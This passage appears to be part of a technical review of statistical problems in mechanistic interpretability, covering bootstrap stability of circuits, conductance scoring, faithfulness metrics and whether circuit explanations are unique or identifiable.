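### Why would a bootstrap look worse than new data?

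Surprisingly, redrawing the same prompts changes the circuits more than generating new ones. Duplicates are an obvious possible cause, since a bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times. But they don't make the average scores too variable. The bootstrap works because the average of $n$ prompts drawn with replacement varies around the original average by about as much as the average of $n$ new prompts varies around the true average.

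If anything, bootstrap circuits should agree with each other more than circuits from new datasets of the same size, because all bootstrap datasets share the chance variation in the original sample. If no edge had any effect, the average scores from two new datasets would be uncorrelated across edges of similar variability, while those from two bootstrap datasets would have a correlation of about 0.5.

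The datasets themselves probably differed. On the indirect-object task, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full network on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and on 15% in the experiment with new datasets. Duplicate prompts can't cause a gap that large. Méloux and colleagues used both an existing indirect-object dataset and a program that generates new prompts, so the two columns may well come from different kinds of prompt. A difference in dataset size could have a similar effect on the overlap, since averages over more prompts are more stable. The results therefore don't show that circuits are more robust to new prompts than to sampling noise. A fair comparison would require generating one dataset, bootstrapping it, and then generating more datasets of the same size with the same program.

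### The effect of the settings

A circuit can also change when the data stay the same but the search settings differ. For the greater-than task in Llama Instruct, Méloux and colleagues report an index of 0.086 between two circuits, which they call almost disjoint. One search summed the scores and replaced activations with averages, while the other took the median score and replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts.

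The first circuit has 28 edges and the second has 10, so the index could not have been higher than 10/28, or 0.36. An index of 0.086 corresponds to three shared edges, which is still poor agreement, but part of the low score comes from the difference in size. When only the replacement differed, the circuits had 16 and 28 edges and the index was 0.57. For those sizes, 0.57 means that the larger circuit contains the whole smaller one, though the index alone looks like moderate disagreement. Researchers who compare circuits of different sizes should also report the share of the smaller circuit that the larger one contains.

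### A threshold or a frequency for each edge

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. In their bootstrap results, only the single-edge circuit would pass.

A fixed threshold is stricter for small circuits. Replacing one edge in a circuit of seven gives an index of 6/8, or 0.75, which fails. Replacing three edges in a circuit of 30 gives 27/33, or 0.82, which passes.

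The average index also doesn't show which edges are unstable. Suppose two circuits of 30 edges typically share 20, for an index of 0.5. The same 20 edges might appear every time while the other ten are random, or there might be 45 candidate edges that each appear two-thirds of the time. The researcher can report 20 edges with confidence in the first case but none in the second. The inclusion frequency of each edge, the share of circuits that contain it, distinguishes the two cases.

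The edge from MLP layer 10 to the output appeared in 91.5% of the 330 greater-than circuits. Only four of the 464 edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and about half appeared in fewer than 10%. The searches varied in both settings and data, so these frequencies combine instability from both sources.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) uses inclusion frequencies to measure only sensitivity to settings. The method scores the edges for one prompt once, then prunes them with several thresholds. Edges kept every time form the core, other edges kept at least half the time are "contingent", and the rest are "noise". "Noise" is too strong a label, because an edge can fail strict thresholds just by having a modest effect. In one analysis, the correlation between an edge's frequency and its approximate ablation effect was only 0.29.

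Parekh adapted the idea from stability selection, a statistical method that resamples the data and can limit the number of false discoveries under certain assumptions. Parekh acknowledges that varying the thresholds gives no such guarantee. An edge could pass every threshold because of chance patterns in the data, so counting how often it appears across settings can't replace counting how often it appears across bootstrap datasets.

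A researcher can also bootstrap the edge scores. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, applied EAP-IG to ten samples of indirect-object prompts and found that 9.1% of GPT-2's edges scored positive in some samples and negative in others. They removed edges whose confidence interval was not clearly on one side of zero. On validation data, the circuits then performed the task better in all six combinations of network and task. But in four of the six, the circuits matched the full network's overall behaviour less closely.

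However, their intervals are too narrow because they divide the standard deviation of the bootstrap scores by the square root of the number of bootstrap datasets. That standard deviation is already the standard error. For an edge with an average score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2 over ten bootstrap datasets, their interval runs from 0.26 to 1.74, but the correct one runs from about −1.4 to 3.4, so the edge's sign is uncertain. As with repeated runs of TCAV, adding more bootstrap datasets would shrink their interval without adding information about the edge.

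### Conductance scoring

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that part of the instability comes from how EAP-IG weights its gradients. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, which is accurate if the activation changes evenly as the input moves from corrupted to clean. Otherwise, gradients from stretches where the activation barely moved count too much. Their method, CEAP, uses a quantity called conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation over that step. With $K$ steps, the two scores are

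$$\text{IG} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}(x^k), \qquad \text{Conductance} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}(x^k)\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

One of their examples shows the difference. Over three equal stretches of the path, an activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. Conductance gives $1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67$, which is the true effect. Integrated gradients multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11. A second activation has a true effect of 1, and both methods score it correctly. Integrated gradients therefore ranks the weaker activation first. (The paper prints both of its integrated-gradients scores three times too large, which doesn't change their order.)

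Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks branches correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. Real networks are more complicated, so the proof doesn't guarantee correct rankings there.

To test stability, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 for each task, and handled each sentence template separately. In two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. Both methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so the gain in overlap didn't come from choosing edges irrelevant to the task. This is good evidence that the scoring formula contributes to the instability. It doesn't show how much of the instability in Llama CEAP would remove, because Wu and colleagues used other models and sampled the prompts differently.

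### Different templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits formed two groups that matched the sentence templates. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially, but those in different groups hardly overlapped. An average over both groups may describe neither well, and resampling the prompts changes how much each template contributes to the average.

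In one case, the difference affected behaviour too. Circuits for two prompts with different templates had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126. They shared about 164 edges, ten times as many as expected by chance. On the second prompt, the full network gave the right verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones. The prompt's own circuit kept a lead of 7 points, but with the first prompt's circuit the wrong forms led by 22. The second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first prompt, keeping 26 points of a 35-point lead.

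Wu and colleagues conclude from such results that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in unlimited ways. This goes further than the evidence, because new templates might reuse circuits already found. On the greater-than task, the circuits for most templates formed a continuum rather than separate groups. Still, the practical advice to search within each template and test the resulting circuit on the others is sound.

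### Large scores from small denominators

Faithfulness scores can also vary wildly between prompts when the circuit is reasonable. Wu and colleagues measure how far a circuit falls short with

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{full}}}\right|,$$

where $Q$ is the change in the task score when the input goes from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Suppose $Q$ is 0.50 for the full network and 0.40 for the circuit. Then $U$ is 0.2. On another prompt, the values are 0.01 and 0.11. The circuit is again off by 0.10, but $U$ is 10.

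In one set of agreement prompts, most prompts had a low $U$, but one reached about 20. The highest values generally came from prompts where the full network's response was close to zero. On those prompts, the edge scores were also spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size left out a larger share of the total score.

Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the responses over all prompts before dividing. In the two-prompt example, this gives $|1 - 0.51/0.51| = 0$, because the positive and negative errors cancel. Dividing the total absolute error by the total response, $0.20/0.51 = 0.39$, avoids both the cancellation and the problem of small denominators. The average squared gap that Shi and colleagues use also avoids small denominators, because it involves no division by the response.

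Méloux and colleagues measured edge overlap and the share of prompts on which the circuit and the network give different answers. Neither measure divides by the network's response, so small denominators don't explain their results.

### The instability that remains

Mixed templates can't account for all the instability either. The agreement prompts in the study by Méloux and colleagues all had the form "The" plus a noun, yet the Llama circuits still had bootstrap indices of only 0.66 and 0.69. Better scoring might raise those figures, but even exact effects vary between prompts, so edges near the cut-off will still appear in some resampled circuits and not in others.

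Experiments with ACDC, a search method that doesn't use gradients, support this. ACDC patches edges one at a time and removes those that barely change the output. Bayat Makou and colleagues grouped words by how common they are and ran ACDC on three separately generated datasets for each group. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, always in the same format. Circuits for the same group of words had an average index of 0.795 in the smallest Pythia model and 0.385 in the largest. Chance alone would give about 0.18 for the smallest model, because its circuits contained 31% of its edges, and about 0.014 for the largest.

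These repeated searches provide a baseline for comparing circuits. In the largest model, circuits from the same group of words had an index of 0.385, and circuits for different groups had a barely lower index of 0.366. Without the baseline, the 0.366 might suggest that the network handles rare and common words differently.

Circuits with low overlap can still behave similarly. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared only in the circuits for one group of words and added them to the edges that all groups shared. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other groups was 81% to 97% of the gain on the group itself. When they kept only the edges found in most of the repeated searches, accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so combining searches can make a circuit more accurate as well as more stable.

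## What statistical significance leaves undecided about cause and uniqueness

With enough prompts and fixed settings, a circuit search will usually return nearly the same edges every time. That circuit could still be one of several that explain the network's behaviour equally well, and more prompts would not reveal the others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four errors, which the film-review latent can illustrate:

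| Error | Example | Would more reviews help? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The true gap in firing rates is not 20 points | Yes |
| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | Sentiment is spread over many latents, so no single latent tracks it well | No |
| Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Another latent fires on exactly the same reviews, and the network uses only one of the two | No |
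| Mismatch: the measured quantity differs from the claim | The study measures when the latent fires, but claims that the latent makes the network treat a review as positive | No |

More reviews narrow the interval around the 20 points, but they don't remove every estimation error. An uncorrected test would still pass 5% of unrelated latents, and the result could still depend on the firing threshold. For the other three errors, a larger sample only makes the same wrong or ambiguous answer more precise.

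One finding can involve several of these errors. Leaving the search through a random BERT uncorrected was an estimation error. Taking the coloured cells as evidence that the network computes sentiment would also be a mismatch error, because a correlation with a label does not show that the network computes it.

### Why observed activations can't settle cause

Researchers usually choose latents by observing which ones fire on certain texts, and then intervene on them, for example by ablating them. Guo and colleagues tested how well observation predicts the effect of an intervention. In four pairs of a language model and an SAE, they selected latents while limiting the false discovery rate. They then predicted in two ways how ablating each latent would change the log-probability of the right answer.

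One prediction came from a probe. Guo and colleagues regressed the log-probability on the latent's score at the last token, then multiplied the slope by the average change in that score under ablation. For the other prediction, they multiplied the network's gradient by the change in activations under ablation, as attribution patching does.

The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. It often predicted no change because many latents never fired at the last token, the only token it used. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects. For steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations, the effect calculated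 from the gradient was typically 3% to 5% of what the original probe implied.

The gradient unsurprisingly did well, since it is the derivative of the function that the intervention disturbs, but it is reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered by five times a latent's highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was far off for most latents.

A simple case shows why the probe can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are equal on every text, and the output always equals their common value $x$. A probe on $h_1$ finds a slope of exactly 1, so it implies that raising $h_1$ by 1 will raise the output by 1. But the network could be following any of these rules:

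| Rule | Output on every observed text | Effect of raising $h_1$ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $x$ | +1 |
| $h_2$ | $x$ | 0 |
| $3h_2 - 2h_1$ | $x$ | −2 |

All three rules give the same output on every text, so a researcher cannot distinguish them using any correlation, p-value or probe weight computed from those texts. Raising $h_1$ alone puts the network in a state where $h_1$ and $h_2$ differ, which no text has produced. The researcher has to intervene or calculate the gradient to find out what happens in that state.

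Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an intervention shifts activations, on average, at least partly along a direction in which the observed activations never vary. The observations then determine neither the size nor the sign of the intervention's effect, unless the researcher can rule out some of the possible rules beforehand. In their data, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so the activations within a group differed along at most ten dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside those dimensions. More varied prompts could reduce the problem, but not for activations that always move together.

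The distinction affects which latents a researcher would choose. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the latent that an observational method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results. They also used gradients to choose up to ten latents per task. On new prompts, these latents had larger average ablation effects than latents chosen by correlation in every combination of model and task. They had larger effects than latents chosen by the more elaborate observational method in only three of the four models.

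### Deleting a direction doesn't delete the information

When an intervention has an effect, it shows that the network is sensitive to that change. Probing studies often make the stronger claim that the network needs the information the probe found. The usual test deletes the probe's direction from the activations and measures how much the network's accuracy drops. Jiang shows that this test can be misleading, whether the drop is large or zero, because the information often remains in the layer after the deletion.

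Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second copy. If later layers use the first copy, the network's accuracy collapses even though the layer still contains $y$. If they use the second copy, accuracy stays the same even when the network depends entirely on $y$.

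Researchers can check for this by fitting a new probe after the deletion. In 58 of Jiang's 60 small networks, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original. In a Transformer trained to track bracket nesting, the deletion reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but the new probe did as well as the original.

Jiang instead keeps fitting probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. Deleting one direction had reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most about 5% on two tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and combining permutations. Deleting the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network design, while deleting random sets reduced it by less than 4%. The exception was the Mamba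 design described earlier, where results varied widely across its four networks. In one of them, a new probe was at chance after 23 deletions, but the network still did the task perfectly well.

These results are much better evidence of necessity, but the deleted sets were large, often close to 100 of a layer's 128 dimensions. The random sets had the same number of directions but weren't matched for whatever else the deleted directions carried. Jiang therefore claims only that the networks can't do the task without those directions. A property encoded nonlinearly could also remain after the procedure.

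Ablation can also remove something other than what the claim is about. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect carried over to new questions. These results alone don't establish that the neurons hold knowledge about capitals.

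But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the preference barely changed. The neurons took almost the same values for every question, so they could carry little information about which capital was right. Zeroing them removed a constant that the rest of the network relied on. The results still support the claim that the network needs these neurons, but not the claim that they carry information about Paris. The random-neuron control couldn't distinguish between these claims.

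### Two pathways, one output

A circuit that reproduces the network's output perfectly may not be the only one that does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which the input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy $X$, and the network outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals $X$.

The four candidate circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty one. To run a circuit, the researcher sets every node outside it to 0. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever $X$ is 1. The other three are right for every input, so testing more inputs would not distinguish between them.

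A preference for small circuits rules out {A, B} but doesn't distinguish {A} from {B}. Swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that doesn't depend on how the nodes are labeled must give both circuits the same score.

Interventions on single nodes do separate the candidates. A circuit predicts that forcing a node outside it will have no effect, which gives these predictions:

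| Intervention | Network's output | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | $X$ | 0 | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set B to 0 | $X$ | $X$ | 0 | $X$ |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every row, so a researcher who preferred small circuits would have discarded the only circuit that predicts the results of the interventions. In the last two rows, ablating either node alone leaves the output unchanged, because the other node compensates.

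The same problem arises in statistics whenever a model isn't identifiable, meaning that different parameter values give the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood can't distinguish them. For example, suppose a researcher gives the film-review probe the same latent twice. Only the sum of the two weights affects the fit, so weights of 0.81 and 0 have the same likelihood as 0 and 0.81, or 2 and −1.19. With circuits, the data are the results of whatever experiments the researcher runs on the network. The two-pathway circuit is not identifiable from inputs and outputs alone, but it becomes identifiable once the experiments include interventions on A and B.

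### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Their first approach was to find circuits and then the algorithms each one could implement. Of all the network's subnetworks, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to assign logic gates such as AND and OR to its neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

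They then started with two algorithms that compute XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could represent each intermediate step. To test a match, they replaced a neuron's value with its value on another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even these interventions, which are richer than ablations, didn't single out one explanation.

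The median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number fell as gates were added, up to about four. A language model performs far more tasks, so results from small single-task networks may overstate how ambiguous its explanations are. However, the last few layers of a somewhat larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

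The counts also include explanations that hardly differ. In one network the paper describes in detail, two of the matching algorithms are the same computation with the labels 0 and 1 swapped at two neurons. Some gate assignments differ only on combinations of values that never occur. Other differences are real, since in the same network either of two neurons could serve as "at least one input is 1", much like A and B in the two-pathway example. So the evidence for more than one explanation is strong, but a total such as 45,543 is a poor guide to how many are worth distinguishing.

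### Competing circuits in language models

Language models are too large to search exhaustively for circuits, but researchers can look for counterexamples to uniqueness. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, about twice as many as expected by chance. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt.

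This clearly shows that perfect accuracy doesn't identify a single circuit, but it is less clear that GPT-2 uses two separate mechanisms. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second one's edges in place, yet accuracy drops to 46%, about the level of guessing. If the circuits were parallel pathways like A and B, the network would still work after losing one of them. The shared edges may be crucial, or the search may have assembled a subnetwork that can do the task in a way the full network doesn't. The accuracy measure is also lenient, because it requires only that the right name be more probable than the wrong one.

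Yavuz tested whether different subsets of a known group of neurons could have the same effect. The models answered questions that require two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from him to Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step alone, and in 28 of 32 cases the model came to prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") over the right one. Random neurons never had this effect. Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preference.

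Two such subsets may be parts of one mechanism, because when a computation runs through several steps in sequence, disturbing any one of them can change the answer. Some of the effect was general disruption, since copying activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably. The result still shows that the 12 neurons are not one indispensable unit.

Circuits that look different are rivals only if they also behave differently. The circuits for rare and common words in the previous section behaved almost the same. To check that their method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to switch between two rules, and the circuits in those networks differed in both behaviour and structure. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports that circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, found under 7,561 combinations of published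 settings, agreed with each other's behaviour barely more than chance would predict. They also led to contradictory conclusions, with 48% of the circuits placing the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones.

The two results are compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words and kept the search method fixed, while *Explanation Multiplicity* varied the method. Many of the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* may also be poor. A third of them had only ten edges, and about half qualified under a measure that rejected only 13 of 3,960 candidates. Poor circuits can disagree without being equally good explanations. They would still matter to an auditor, who may see only the one circuit that a company's chosen settings produced.

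### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and report every explanation that fits equally well. This requires three choices: which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. If $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, the error of an explanation $e$ is

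$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big)\right],$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two answers. The best explanation has the smallest $L$. For a probe, the questions ask for labels given activations, and $D$ is the classification loss. For a circuit, they usually ask for the network's output on a set of prompts.

The four errors are then easier to tell apart. If even the smallest $L$ is large, the allowed explanations are too limited. If several explanations tie for the smallest $L$, the problem isn't identifiable, and the tied explanations form an equivalence class. Estimation error comes from calculating $L$ on finitely many questions and prompts. There is a mismatch when the questions in $\mu$ aren't the ones the claim is about.

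In the two-pathway example, a researcher who has seen only inputs and outputs should report "A alone, B alone or both". Adding questions can shorten this list but never lengthen it, as long as at least one allowed explanation fits all the answers exactly. A researcher can also shorten the list by allowing fewer explanations, but then the shorter list depends partly on the assumption that the excluded explanations are wrong.

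Whether two circuits count as equivalent also depends on the level of detail used to describe them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves that any two circuits with the same outputs are simplified versions of some third, more detailed circuit. Without a fixed level of detail, all circuits with the same outputs could therefore count as equivalent. The paper concludes that comparing interpretations at all requires accepting some ambiguity.

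The proposal is hard to carry out because nobody can list every good circuit in a language model. Resampling the prompts doesn't produce the list either, because a search method that always prefers circuit A to circuit B would return only A every time and look stable. Deliberately searching for alternatives, as Chen and colleagues did, at least shows whether there is more than one good circuit.

### Is a statistical framing the right remedy?

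Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems without a general statistical framework. Conductance scoring, for example, made circuits more stable by correcting a formula. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, however, that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. Better methods can help, because noisy methods cause some of the instability, but no scoring formula can distinguish {A} from {B} using only inputs and outputs.

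Others hold that a network runs one true algorithm, which research should aim to recover. Méloux and colleagues don't dispute this, but they point out that the evidence must then single out that algorithm, which is again the question of identifiability. They add that physicists have worked with a similar ambiguity, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different entities and make the same predictions. Someone who believes in one true algorithm can answer that networks are easier to study than nature because researchers can set any activation to any value. In the two-pathway example, this was enough to settle the question. In a large network, however, some pathways may take over only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them.

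Simplicity is the traditional way to choose between theories that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that simplicity is a legitimate preference but doesn't guarantee a single answer, because {A} and {B} are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether one extra node is a good enough reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. Defenders of simplicity can fairly respond that it should only break ties between explanations that pass every available test, including interventions. Used this way, it would not have discarded {A, B}.

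The remaining alternative is to judge explanations by their usefulness. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a larger safety goal. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents the same change as a way to get results that researchers can test on today's models. On this view, it often doesn't matter whether an explanation is unique. For example, suppressing the refusal feature restored most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy, and that gain was real even if another feature would have worked as well.

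*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this practical aim, but notes that a usefulness benchmark also needs a null model and a measure of uncertainty. Without them, a method can seem useful by chance, or because any intervention of the same size would have helped. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that largely supports Google DeepMind's change of direction, warns, based on Goodhart's law, that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the more it may drift from the goal it stands for. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that the practical value of the most important breakthroughs is nearly impossible to foresee, giving Newton and Darwin as examples.

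Uniqueness can also matter for practical reasons. A researcher can monitor the two-pathway network by watching only A, because A always equals the output, but must disable both A and B to stop the network from ever producing a 1.
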